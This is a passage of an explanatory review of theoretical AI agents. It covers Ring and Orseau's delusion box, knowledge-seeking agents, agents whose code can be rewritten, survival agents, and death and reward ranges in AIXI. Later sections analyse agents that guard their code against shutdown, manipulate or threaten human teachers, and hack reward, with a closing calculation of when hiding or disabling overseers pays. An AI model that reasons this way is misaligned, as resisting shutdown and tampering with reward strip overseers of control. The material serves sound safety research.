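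Friston replies that the objection confuses two quantities. H(s) measures how varied the sensations are, and is low in a dark room. H(s | m) is the average surprise of those sensations for an organism with model m, and his principle concerns only this quantity. An animal whose model leads it to expect a rich, changing world will find a dark room surprising and leave. Animals that evolved to live in caves have models that predict darkness.

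Christopher Thornton, the information theorist in the conversation, objects that this makes the principle compatible with almost any behaviour. He imagines four camera robots at a football match that all minimise surprise but calculate probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in the picture, the first robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edge, the second does nothing, the third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag, and the fourth recognises a pink elephant and flees. Friston answers that evolution, or the robots' designer, would select the model with the lowest average surprise in its environment.

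Sun and Firestone (2020) renew Thornton's objection in *The Dark Room Problem*. They argue that if an organism is said to leave dark rooms because it predicts that it will not stay in them, the explanation is either false or so flexible that it fits any behaviour. They also reject the answer that hunger would drive the organism out. Following the philosopher Colin Klein, they point out that hunger in a dark room is predictable, so it gives a surprise-minimiser no reason to act.

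Friston's reply to the dark-room problem does not apply to Ring and Orseau's predictor. The predictor's prior ρ gives probabilities for percepts after each possible action, but contains no fixed expectation about where the agent will spend its time. The prior also changes with experience, so an agent that has received enough zeros will expect more zeros. The predictor lacks the prior preferences about future sensations that, according to *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, are part of an organism's model and lead it to leave the dark room.

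Designers could give the predictor preferences about its inputs, for example a permanent expectation of seeing a busy street. It would then leave a dark room, but it could also use the delusion box to produce images of a busy street. A fixed expectation about inputs works like the goal-seeking agent's test, and the box can satisfy it in the same way.

A later exchange about organisms resembles this case. In *Controlled Optimism* (2020), Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue that built-in optimistic predictions, such as an expectation of adequate blood sugar even during a famine, drive organisms to look for food. In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone respond by adding a drip and a thermostat to the room, so that it meets every bodily expectation. They call this the "Homeostatic Room" and doubt that a person would stay in it. They accept that optimistic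 predictions might also cover seeing friends or going on hikes, though a delusion box could fake those experiences too.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) offer a different reply in *Curious Inferences*, arguing that minimising prediction error over the long term favours curious actions that lead out of the dark room. This could work for an agent that will eventually have to deal with the outside world, since early errors would help it avoid later ones, but a predictor that can use the delusion box forever has no later errors to avoid.

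The delusion box also differs from the dark room in that it gives the agent false inputs, whereas a person in a dark room sees accurately that it is dark. This difference matters for organisms. The drip in the Homeostatic Room provides real nourishment, but an animal that only faked its blood-sugar signal would starve, and natural selection would work against such animals. Ring and Orseau's predictor was not shaped by selection and, at this stage of their argument, cannot die.

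People leave dark rooms, which is a problem for a theory that people minimise surprise. This is not evidence against Statement 3, which concerns an artificial agent whose utility function rewards only correct predictions.

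## Knowledge-seeking agents

Ring and Orseau's fourth agent is a knowledge-seeking agent, whose utility rises when its inputs rule out possible environments. They argue that, unlike the reward-seeking, goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, it does not constantly use the delusion box.

### Utility from ruling out environments

The agent's utility is the negative of the weight that the prior gives to its history:

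u(h) = −ρ(h)

This weight falls only when a percept contradicts some of the programs still consistent with the history, so a low ρ(h) means that experience has eliminated most of the initial weight. Programs count by weight rather than number, so under AIXI's prior, ruling out one 2-bit program lowers ρ(h) as much as ruling out 256 programs of 10 bits each.

The horizon function w(t, k) is 1 when k − t equals a constant m, and 0 otherwise, so the agent counts only its utility at one future step. In this example, that step is the third from now, and ρ(h) is 1 at the start. The agent can read a nearby notice, which halves ρ(h) immediately but leaves nothing else to learn. Or it can spend two uninformative steps walking to a library, then read a book that divides ρ(h) by 16.

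| Plan | ρ(h) after steps 1, 2 and 3 | Sum of the three utilities | Utility at step 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the notice | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Go to the library | 1, 1, 1/16 | −2.06 | −0.06 |

The knowledge-seeking agent goes to the library because it counts only how much it will have learned by the third step. An agent that summed its utility over all three steps would read the notice instead.

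The agent could procrastinate because the step that counts toward its value moves forward as time passes. If a drawer contained the only thing left to learn, opening it now would have the same value as opening it one step later. The model's fixed rule for breaking ties could then make the agent wait every time.

### Statement 4

Statement 4 is that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent will not consistently use the delusion box. The argument is essentially the reverse of the one for the prediction-seeking agent:

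1. The agent programs the box to output a sequence that it has written itself.
2. Every environment with such a box produces the same sequence, whatever its inner environment is like, so the sequence cannot eliminate any of them.
3. However long the agent uses the box in this way, ρ(h) cannot fall below the combined weight of the environments that contain a box.
4. Percepts from the inner environment can eliminate environments that contain a box but describe the rest of the world wrongly. They can bring ρ(h) down towards the weight of the true program alone.
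5. The true program weighs less than the whole group, so the agent can reach a higher utility by leaving the box alone.

In the earlier example, the prediction-seeking agent could use the box to avoid up to 980 errors about the inner environment. The knowledge-seeking agent looks for those errors, since each one eliminates at least half of the remaining weight.

In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau says that although an agent can fake a reward, it cannot give itself new knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put into its own input. He suspects that knowledge-seeking may be the only non-trivial utility function with this property.

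This intuition assumes unlimited computing power. An ideal agent can predict the output of any program it writes. A real machine could send the box a program that generates random-looking digits, and be unable to predict the next digit without running the program. If the machine's utility depended on how unpredictable its percepts were, the box could then keep providing it with utility.

### What Statement 4 leaves open

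The word "consistently" allows for some use of the box. An agent that is unsure whether a box exists, or how it works, can learn something by trying it. The agent could also program the box to change its percepts reversibly, for example by swapping black and white in every camera image. This would lose no information, so it could continue indefinitely. The argument rules out only a lasting switch to percepts that carry no information about the inner environment.

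It also assumes that the agent can still learn something from the inner environment within its horizon. Once the agent can't, every action has the same value, including using the box.

Statement 4 is also limited to an agent that already knows its true environment. The agent uses this knowledge only for planning. Its utility is still −ρ(h), calculated from the original prior, so it seeks the observations from which an agent with only that prior would learn most. Ring and Orseau write only that they "expect" the learning agent to behave similarly.

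They hold the same expectation for the other learning agents, although Orseau had already shown that AIXI can stop exploring and remain suboptimal. The expectation is better supported for the knowledge-seeking agent. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau proved that this agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions, meaning that the value of its behaviour converges to the best possible value. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes this guarantee as covering all deterministic computable environments.

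The guarantee makes permanent self-deception difficult. In a deterministic environment with a finite description, the agent can learn only a finite amount, so its expected information gains eventually shrink towards zero. If the best possible gains must shrink too, the agent cannot keep using the delusion box forever while the inner environment still offers much to learn within its horizon.

### The noise problem

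The proof covers deterministic environments, and in noisy ones the utility −ρ(h) can reward the agent for learning almost nothing. Suppose the agent watches ten flips of a fair coin. Each result rules out programs with about half of the remaining weight, so ten flips divide ρ(h) by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. If the world is a deterministic program, the agent has learned ten facts about it, but they don't help it predict the next flip or anything else.

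The problem is clearer when the agent's hypotheses can be probabilistic. The weight of a history, ρ(h), is then an average of its probabilities under the hypotheses. If the coin is fair under every hypothesis, the ten results have a probability of 1/1,024 under each. Observing them reduces ρ(h) by a factor of 1,024 but leaves the relative probabilities of the hypotheses unchanged.

Orseau acknowledges in the interview that the 2011 agent might stare forever at the noise on a detuned television, and that one could well call this self-delusion. The delusion box cannot create such noise because it runs a deterministic program. But if the inner environment contains a television, the agent can watch noise without the box.

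Programs that stop without producing a percept can cause a similar mistake. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* gives an example with two equally likely environments and an agent that seeks unpredictable percepts. After action α, each environment produces a percept with probability 0.1, and the percept reveals which environment it is. After action β, both produce the same percept with probability 0.5, so the agent learns nothing. If the agent uses these probabilities unscaled, it values α at about 0.43 and β at 0.5, and chooses β. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 corrects this error but does not solve the problem with the coin.

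### Expected information gain

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, replaced −ρ(h) with a measure of how much the agent's beliefs change. They called the agent KL-KSA, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Write p(ν) for the probability that the agent currently gives hypothesis ν. Its uncertainty about which hypothesis is true is the entropy of these probabilities, measured in bits:

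uncertainty = −Σ p(ν) · log₂ p(ν), over all hypotheses ν

The information gain from a percept is the uncertainty before it minus the uncertainty after it. The agent cannot know the percept in advance, so it averages over the possibilities. Aslanides shows that this average can also be written as:

expected gain = Σ p(ν) · Σ ν(o) · log₂(ν(o) / ρ(o))

The first sum is over hypotheses and the second is over percepts. ν(o) is the probability of percept o under one hypothesis, and ρ(o) is the agent's prediction, which averages over all the hypotheses. If a coin is fair under every hypothesis, both are 1/2, so their ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the expected gain is 0 however many times the agent flips the coin.

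The following constructed example compares this coin with two other sources of percepts. A second coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and a drawer is equally likely to be empty or full.

| Action | Average unpredictability | Part due to noise | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the fair coin | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Flip the suspicious coin | 0.81 bits | 0.5 bits | 0.31 bits |
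| Open the drawer | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

An agent that seeks unpredictable percepts prefers the fair coin to the suspicious one and is indifferent between the fair coin and the drawer. KL-KSA opens the drawer first, then flips the suspicious coin, and never has a reason to flip the fair one. If all hypotheses are deterministic, the noise column contains only zeros, so the two kinds of agent have the same values, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) confirms.

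Orseau and colleagues prove that KL-KSA learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take, a guarantee that AIXI lacks. The result applies when the agent considers all stochastic computable environments.

They also show that the agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. In the interview, Orseau explains why this matters for self-delusion. If knowledge meant predicting all one's future percepts correctly, an agent could succeed by jumping into a trap where every action has the same result. KL-KSA assigns no value to such a jump, because the agent would learn nothing from a future that every hypothesis predicts equally well. This protects the agent from traps it foresees, but it can still fall into one that it considers unlikely.

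### Knowledge-seeking agents in simulated mazes

Aslanides compared three knowledge-seeking agents, KL-KSA, Square and Shannon, in AIXIjs, the software he also used for the wireheading demonstration. Square and Shannon seek percepts they consider improbable. Square's utility is the negative of the percept's probability, and Shannon's is the negative logarithm of that probability. Both collect utility at every step, whereas Ring and Orseau's agent counts it at one distant step.

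In one maze, Aslanides placed a noise source next to the starting position. The source drew percepts at random from a set so large that each was less probable than anything the agents expected to find elsewhere. Square and Shannon stopped exploring and watched the noise, while KL-KSA ignored it and explored normally.

He then tested the agents in his standard maze, where the only noise came from the dispenser's random payouts. Some agents knew the maze in advance except for the dispenser's position, while others had to learn about each square separately. The table gives the percentage of reachable squares each agent had visited after 200 steps, averaged over 50 runs, with one standard deviation.

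| Agent | Maze known except for the dispenser | Every square to be learned |
|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Square | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

The first column measures squares visited, not knowledge gained. Once KL-KSA found the dispenser in the known maze, it had nothing left to learn. All its actions then had equal value, so it wandered at random and visited more squares. Square and Shannon stayed on the dispenser, the only remaining source of unpredictable percepts. Aslanides attributes at least part of KL-KSA's lead to its random walk.

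The second column is better evidence because agents there could still learn from unvisited squares. KL-KSA visited almost all the squares. Aslanides suggests that Shannon did worse than Square because its utility has no upper limit, which can lead its planner to pursue percepts that have almost no chance of occurring.

These experiments support using information gain in noisy environments, but they don't test Statement 4, because the mazes contained no square that let an agent rewrite its percepts.

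### Suitability for artificial general intelligence

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best choice for an artificial general intelligence, a machine with broad abilities comparable to a person's. The real world offers an agent many ways to deceive itself, but a knowledge-seeking agent must keep interacting with the inner environment to gain utility. They also argue that it behaves as designed even when the environment can rewrite its code.

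The knowledge-seeking agent is designed only to gather knowledge. Hibbard objects that its utility and horizon functions are very specialised, whereas people will want to build agents for many purposes and will need a way to keep all of them from deluding themselves. A cleaning robot with this utility function might try a new solvent on one stain to see what happened, but it would have no reason to clean the next stain if it could already predict the result.

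Orseau (2014) considers the agent's independence from human goals an advantage. In *Universal knowledge-seeking agents*, the journal version of his earlier paper, he points out that AIXI needs a teacher to define its tasks through rewards. He argues that AIXI is therefore not fully autonomous and may be an incomplete definition of a generally intelligent agent. The knowledge-seeking agent needs no teacher, but removing the reward also removes the designers' way of telling the agent what they want, and nothing replaces it.

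An agent that seeks only knowledge also has no reason to respect anyone's aims. Setting fire to a building could teach the robot more than sweeping it, and the occupants' distress would matter only as a source of percepts. Avoiding traps would not prevent this, because a trap in this theory is something that ends the agent's own learning. Statement 4 therefore gives a reason to expect the agent to stay in contact with the world, but not to expect it to be safe or useful.

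### Information gain as a rule for exploration

Later researchers used information gain to guide exploration in agents that also pursue other goals. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* describes BayesExp, an agent that Lattimore designed to correct AIXI's tendency to stop exploring. At each decision, BayesExp calculates the most information it could expect to gain by exploring. If this exceeds a threshold, it seeks knowledge for a whole planning period. Otherwise it takes one step that maximises expected reward, as AIXI would, and checks again.

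The threshold falls towards zero over time, so BayesExp never permanently ignores a small chance of learning something. The proportion of steps it spends exploring also falls towards zero. With suitable discounting of future reward, its behaviour approaches the best possible, on average over time, in every computable stochastic environment.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent In General Environments* introduces the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner (Inq), which is more likely to explore when it expects an action to reduce its uncertainty about its environment. With a bounded horizon, the value of Inq's behaviour converges to the best possible value, not just on average over time. Nobody had previously known whether any agent could achieve this in all computable probabilistic environments.

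The idea has also spread beyond reward-maximising agents. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) shows how KL-KSA's measure could motivate agents based on active inference, a theory of action that grew out of Friston's free-energy principle. It traces knowledge-seeking to work by Storck and colleagues in 1995, well before the delusion box. *QKSA*, by Sarkar, Al-Ars and Bertels, adapts the measure to quantum environments, where an agent must infer an unknown quantum process from measurements.

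The measure is slow to compute. In AIXIjs, the worst-case planning time for KL-KSA grows with the square of the number of hypotheses, while for the approximation of AIXI it grows linearly.

Even efficient exploration can be dangerous. Aslanides notes that an agent in an uncertain environment with traps can be asymptotically optimal only if it explores boldly enough to fall into one eventually. The formal guarantee still holds after that, because no behaviour can then do better than any other. In an online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, its author recommends leaving all exploration to a person or another trusted entity. Expected information gain could still help decide when that person should step in.

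Adding knowledge-seeking to a reward-seeking agent does not give it the protection described in Statement 4. BayesExp values knowledge only while it is exploring. When it returns to maximising reward, Statement 1 applies as it does to AIXI.

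## Agents whose own code can be changed

The agents discussed so far could not die, because the program that chose their actions was outside the environment, where nothing could damage it. They therefore lost nothing by using the delusion box. A real robot stores its program on hardware that people and other machines can reach.

Ring and Orseau therefore move the agent's program into the environment. They had begun this in a companion paper, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011), where the environment can read the agent's code but only the agent can change it.

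### The Simpleton Gambit

An environment that can only read the agent's code can still reward the agent for changing it. In the companion paper's Simpleton Gambit, the agent can earn more reward than it could in any other way, but only by turning itself into a program that takes the same default action forever. AlexMennen, in *Simpleton Gambit*, points out that a utility-maximising agent would accept the offer, because it leads to the highest possible utility.

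The offer needed to make an agent give up its intelligence and become a simpleton depends on the agent's utility function. A reward-seeking agent accepts if the simpleton would collect more reward than the intelligent agent could. A goal-seeking agent accepts if the environment offers observations that satisfy its goal test sooner than it could obtain them itself, and a prediction-seeking agent accepts an endless stream of percepts that its prediction rule gets right. Even a knowledge-seeking agent accepts if the environment would show the simpleton more than the intelligent agent could discover alone, because its utility depends on what the history has ruled out and not on whether anyone can still use that knowledge.

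The offer might also be false. AlexMennen notes that an agent that accepts a false offer would do very badly, because it could no longer act to recover. Suppose honest work yields 0.5 per step, while the simpleton receives 1 per step if the offer is real and 0 if it is not. The agent should accept only if it thinks the offer is more than 50% likely to be real, regardless of how many future steps it considers. By contrast, an agent that searches for a delusion box and finds nothing can return to work.

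### Code that the environment can rewrite

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, the environment can also write to the agent's code. Each action now has three parts: a program for the delusion box, an ordinary action, and the code the agent proposes to run next. The environment returns a percept and the code that will actually run, which may differ from what the agent proposed.

The agent's code is stored in the inner environment, but an infinitely fast device outside that environment runs it. The inner environment can therefore copy or delete the text of an incomputable agent, even though it cannot run the agent.

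The value equation has to change as well. AIXI's equation assumes that the agent will choose the best available action at every future step. In the new version, c is the code that the environment returns as part of percept o, and h′ is the history after that percept:

v(h, a) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · [w(t, |h′|) · u(h′) + v(h′, c(h′))]

The term c(h′) is the action that the returned code would choose. The agent still judges the outcome by its original utility function, but it no longer assumes that it will choose the action itself.

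Suppose a robot has ten steps left and earns a reward of 0.6 per step in a corridor. It could enter a server room that gives a reward of 0.9 once, but a machine there would replace its code with a program that earns nothing. An agent that expected to keep control would value the server room at 6.3 (0.9 + 9 × 0.6) and prefer it to the corridor, which is worth 6. Under the new equation, the server room is worth only 0.9.

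Everitt and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, conclude that self-modification is harmless only if an agent anticipates the effects of a change and judges them by its current utility function. An agent that follows the new equation does both. But "harmless" here means harmless by the agent's own utility function, and by that standard the Simpleton Gambit can be worth accepting.

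### The survival agent

Ring and Orseau use the new framework to define a survival agent. Its utility is 1 at each step where its code is identical to its original code, and 0 otherwise. It has the same horizon function as the reward-seeking agent. This agent would refuse the Simpleton Gambit whatever it was offered, because becoming a simpleton would reduce its utility to 0.

The survival agent has some reason to explore, since it can avoid dangers better if it understands its environment, but Statement 5 is that it will stop exploring in some environments. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that does nothing to the agent when it takes action 1. When the agent takes action 0, the environment deletes its code for one step and then restores it. Each use of action 0 loses the agent one unit of utility, so the deletion works like a negative reward. Once the agent assigns this environment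 a high enough probability, it never takes action 0 again, by the same reasoning used to show that AIXI can stop exploring. If action 0 later became harmless, or even necessary for survival, the agent would not find out.

Ring and Orseau think it intuitively clear that the survival agent usually won't use the delusion box, because it can't detect threats to its code from false percepts. The exception is an environment that modifies the code of any agent that doesn't use the box.

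### Why an agent with perfect reward still acts

Statement 6 is that the optimal reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent. Ring and Orseau argue for this under special conditions:

- The agent already knows its true environment, which contains a working box.
- Its code can only be the original program or a simpleton, A₀. The simpleton always takes the same ordinary action, sets the box to output 0, and keeps itself as the next program.
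- The agent can fake its reward and still receive everything the inner environment sends, including the true reward, as ordinary information.

The two agents have the same horizon function, so the argument only has to show that their utilities match. It does this in both directions:

1. If the original code is running, the reward is 1. The optimal agent sets the box to output 1, and an agent that received less would not be optimal.
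2. If the reward is 1, the original code is running. The only alternative is A₀, which sets the box to output 0.

The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original code is running, which is the survival agent's utility function. (The indices differ by one step, because the reward depends on the code that chose the last action, while the survival agent's utility depends on the code returned afterwards. This matters little over a long horizon.)

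The reward-seeking agent protects its code only because it needs that code to keep receiving reward, so its behavior depends heavily on the condition on A₀. If the replacement program instead set the box to output 1 forever, then in an environment without other threats the agent would receive just as much reward after the change and would have no reason to resist it. The survival agent would still have a reason to resist.

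Ring and Orseau believe that the result applies more generally and that real reward-seeking agents with access to a box could behave like survival agents under reasonable circumstances. They also expect an agent that has to learn its environment to behave similarly, and identically in the limit. They do not prove this, and Statement 5 gives reason to doubt it, because a learning agent may stop exploring before it knows which dangers it faces.

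However, the argument undermines the idea that an agent with a perfect source of reward would become passive, because using the box makes survival more valuable. Suppose the box supplies a reward of 1 per step and the agent counts reward over 100 steps. If there is a 1% chance at each step that someone will permanently shut the agent down, it can expect a total of about 63. Reducing the risk to 0.1% raises this to about 95, a gain of about 32. An agent that received 0.2 per step for doing its task would gain only about 6 from the same precaution.

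An agent that uses the delusion box no longer needs its ordinary actions to earn reward, so it can use all of them to survive, by guarding the box, its own code and the hardware that runs that code.

### Goals, predictions and knowledge under threat

The goal-seeking agent faces a conflict, because using the delusion box may require it to replace the observations that would warn it of danger. Ring and Orseau see two likely outcomes. The agent may first reach a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box for long enough to satisfy its goal test. Alternatively, it may pursue the goal without the box, unless that is more dangerous than using it.

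For the prediction-seeking agent, Ring and Orseau assume that the simpleton leaves the percepts unaltered. If the inner environment is complex, the original prediction rule will then make many errors, so the agent has a reason to prevent the replacement. The agent needs information to survive, but gathering it leads to prediction errors. The version that knows its environment can foresee threats without looking, and behaves much like the survival agent. The learning version may blind itself with the delusion box and so miss an approaching threat.

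Statement 7 is that the knowledge-seeking agent does not reduce to a survival agent. Ring and Orseau illustrate this with a simpler agent that receives utility 1 whenever a percept differs from its prediction. They assume that a modified agent receives only predictable zeros, so an incorrect prediction shows that the original code is intact. But an intact agent may also predict a percept correctly, so the equivalence used for Statement 6 fails.

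A survival agent could stay in a sealed bunker forever, but a knowledge-seeking agent would have a reason to leave once it had nothing left to learn there. It might accept some danger to do so, because it values survival only as a means to knowledge. It still protects its code, because it needs that code to choose informative actions later, and Ring and Orseau describe the threat of death as making it "somewhat more timorous".

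### When the environment rewrites the agent's memory

An environment could also change the history that the agent's code reads while leaving the code intact. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) ask whether even an agent with unlimited computing power could detect this. The agent can check whether it would have taken each action recorded in its memory, and if it wouldn't have, the memory is false.

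Orseau and Ring argue that some environments could replace the memories of reward-seeking and prediction-seeking agents infinitely often without leaving any inconsistency. In these environments, the agents eventually settle into behaviour that a computer program can reproduce. The environment can therefore predict what the agent would do and invent a past in which every action matches that prediction.

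The knowledge-seeking agent is harder to deceive. Its actions cannot become permanently predictable, because it would then fail to distinguish environments that differ only in how they respond to other actions. Orseau and Ring argue that an environment can therefore make only a finite number of undetected changes. They acknowledge a gap in the argument, since an environment might transform the existing history into another plausible one without predicting the agent's actions.

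Memory changes can also make random actions useful. In one example, the environment keeps resetting the agent's memory to the same state and gives a reward only when the agent's action differs from the one it took at the second step. A deterministic agent, such as AIXI, repeats its action every time and receives no reward. With two actions available, an agent that chooses by tossing a coin receives a reward about half the time.

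### Death and the range of rewards

Statement 6 also depends on the range of the rewards. Losing the original code brings a reward of 0, the lowest possible reward because rewards run from 0 to 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show that a different range can reverse an agent's attitude to its own survival.

Their analysis starts from a technical feature of AIXI's prior. Some programs stop without producing another percept, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. The probabilities of all the possible next percepts may therefore add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing part as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die:

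P(death after action a) = 1 − Σₒ ξ(o | ha)

Death here means that the agent receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. If the agent's probabilities for the possible next percepts add up to 0.95, it gives death a probability of 0.05. The value equation contains no term for the missing percepts, so they contribute nothing to expected reward. Martin and colleagues prove that death is equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of 0.

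Subtracting the same number from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices, but here it does, because the implicit reward for death stays at 0. In this constructed example, the agent can work for ten steps for a reward of 0.5 per step or die immediately.

| Rewards | Total from working | Total from dying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale | 5 | 0 | Work |
| Every reward reduced by 1 | −5 | 0 | Die |
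| Every reward reduced by 1, including an explicit reward for death | −5 | −10 | Work |

Martin and colleagues prove that an agent with non-negative rewards avoids certain, immediate death if another action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, the agent chooses certain death whenever it can. Both proofs concern an agent that already knows its environment.

The conclusion drawn from Statement 6 depends on the range of rewards. If rewards run from −1 to 0, a delusion box can provide at most 0 per step, which is also the value of death. An agent with a perfect box would then have no reason to protect itself.

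Martin and colleagues suggest that the reward range could be used to build a tripwire that would make an agent terminate itself if it became intelligent enough to threaten people. The proof assumes that the agent already has a means of certain death. An agent without one would have a reason to look for one, and the result places no limit on the damage it might do while searching.

AIXI also has to learn how dangerous its environment is, and it can gather evidence only while it is alive. If the true chance of death is 10% at every step, then after the agent has survived 20 steps, the correct hypothesis has lost about 88% of its weight relative to an otherwise identical hypothesis without the risk, since 0.9²⁰ is about 0.12. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI's estimate of the risk along the path it follows approaches zero, whatever the true risk, though it may still consider an untried action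 deadly. A robot that had crossed a busy road many times could therefore come to regard the crossing as safe while still avoiding a cliff.

### The objection that AIXI stands outside its environment

Ring and Orseau had to replace AIXI's value equation so that their agents would anticipate changes to their own code. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the underlying limitation as common to traditional models of rational action, which treat the agent as cleanly separated from its environment and don't require it to reason about its own parts.

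In his dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob Bensinger objects that AIXI is separated from its environment much as Descartes separated mind from matter, with only percepts and actions crossing the boundary. AIXI can model a delusion box or a computer chip inside a robot, but it cannot represent the chip as the thing that computes AIXI's choices. Every program it considers receives the next action from outside, even after the modelled chip has been destroyed.

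AIXI's incomputability adds to the problem because no computable program can contain an exact copy of AIXI. Bensinger argues that even two physically identical agents of this kind could not fully understand each other, and that one could watch an anvil crush the other without concluding that an anvil would do the same to it.

In the dialogue, a fictional defender of AIXI proposes punishing the agent whenever it approaches danger. Bensinger replies that this teaches the agent what its operators consider dangerous, and that it may ignore the danger when nobody is near the punishment button. Small, temporary punishments also don't teach it to fear a permanent loss.

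The defender then suggests adding programs that halt, so that AIXI can represent death. Bensinger answers that a program that reproduces the agent's past percepts and then halts will be longer than one that continues, so AIXI would give death too little probability.

Martin and colleagues' interpretation partly supports the defender, because AIXI's standard prior already includes programs that stop producing percepts. But their survival result supports Bensinger, because AIXI's estimate of its risk of death falls the longer it survives, even when the danger is real. Neither point addresses damage that leaves the agent running but changes what it does.

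Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, uses the Heating Up game to illustrate the difficulty. An agent can take one of ten prizes from a box, or perform a very demanding computation that would let it take all ten. The box destroys the prizes if it detects too much heat from the agent. Soares argues that AIXI cannot play well because it doesn't account for the possibility that more computation could heat its own hardware.

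In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) considers this a poor example. An approximation of AIXI that controlled its own computations would learn how they affected its percepts, just as it learns the effects of any other action. If it didn't control them, the game would be unfair, though the agent could still learn to predict the heat.

But Wyeth accepts a modified version of the objection, in which overheating makes the agent take actions it did not choose. AIXI would not learn to expect this, because it plans its future actions rather than predicting them. His example is a robot cleaning up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms can corrupt its decisions. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. This is the same mistake as valuing the server room at 6.3.

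### Predicting one's own actions

An obvious remedy is to make AIXI treat its actions as part of the world it has to predict. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. Joint AIXI uses one universal distribution for the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so a hypothesis gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts both.

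Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this approach would fail. Wyeth and Hutter prove that it can fail in a very simple environment, where each percept is a copy of the action before it. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never learns this rule reliably. The probability it assigns to the entire correct sequence of percepts falls towards zero, whereas AIXI's ordinary model keeps this probability above a fixed positive number.

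The proof lets an adversary choose the sequence of actions. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, so Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it would behave well in practice. The theorem is about prediction and does not show that the agent would fail to protect itself.

They also prove that an agent that rescales its probabilities so that they always add up to 1 learns to predict the percepts of any deterministic environment, even when an adversary chooses the actions. They doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. Under that interpretation, rescaling has a drawback, because it sets the estimate to zero.

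Wyeth and Hutter prefer an approach that uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that can answer questions about programs that use the same device. The agent and its environment can then be equally complex, so the agent can include itself among its hypotheses. They note that this approach still assumes unlimited computing power. They are less convinced by a later model in which Orseau and Ring reduce the agent to a collection of bits inside the environment's computation. This model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but it makes so few assumptions that they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence.

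Wyeth combines the oracle with an agent that chooses only its current action and predicts its later ones. This agent could learn that radiation would corrupt its behaviour, and so stay out of the room, but it may lack confidence in its own plans. Wyeth imagines an agent that wants to reach another island and can easily swim there, but could also choose to sink once it is in the water. If it isn't sure it will choose to swim, it may never jump in. He tried to prove that enough self-trust would make such an agent nearly optimal, but a note added to the post says the proof is currently broken. Planning the whole crossing in advance would remove the agent's doubt, but it would also restore the assumption that sent the robot back into the radioactive room.

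## Taking control of the source of reward

A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box has a reason to protect its own code, and so to guard against anyone who could switch it off. Those people may also issue its reward. If the agent only alters the reward signal after they send it, they can still notice and cut the cable that carries it. An agent that controlled those people, or the machines they use, would not face that risk.

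Designers often train a reward function on human feedback because they cannot write a good one by hand. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* points out that an agent can then also change what the function rewards by influencing the feedback, without touching the function's code.

### Hutter and Yudkowsky on the reward button

Hutter's 2012 remarks about drugs and threatened teachers go back to his 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which warns that a sufficiently intelligent agent may raise its reward by psychologically manipulating or threatening its human teachers. He considers this a general sociological problem that any successful AI will cause, since every intelligence superior to humans can manipulate them. Where there is nobody to manipulate, AIXI may hack its reward feedback directly. Hutter thinks it will probably resist, because hacking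 is unlikely to help it survive in the long run, and most people avoid hard drugs for a similar reason.

The comparison with drugs holds only if hacking harms the agent. Suppose honest work yields r̄ per step, a hacked signal yields 1, and hacking gets the agent destroyed immediately with probability s. Over N steps, honest work is worth N · r̄ and hacking is worth N · (1 − s), so the agent hacks when s is below 1 − r̄. An agent that earns 0.5 per step would hack at s = 0.4 but not at s = 0.6. If the agent can first lower s by hiding what it does or disabling whoever would intervene, the danger that Hutter expected to restrain AIXI gives the agent a reason to do so.

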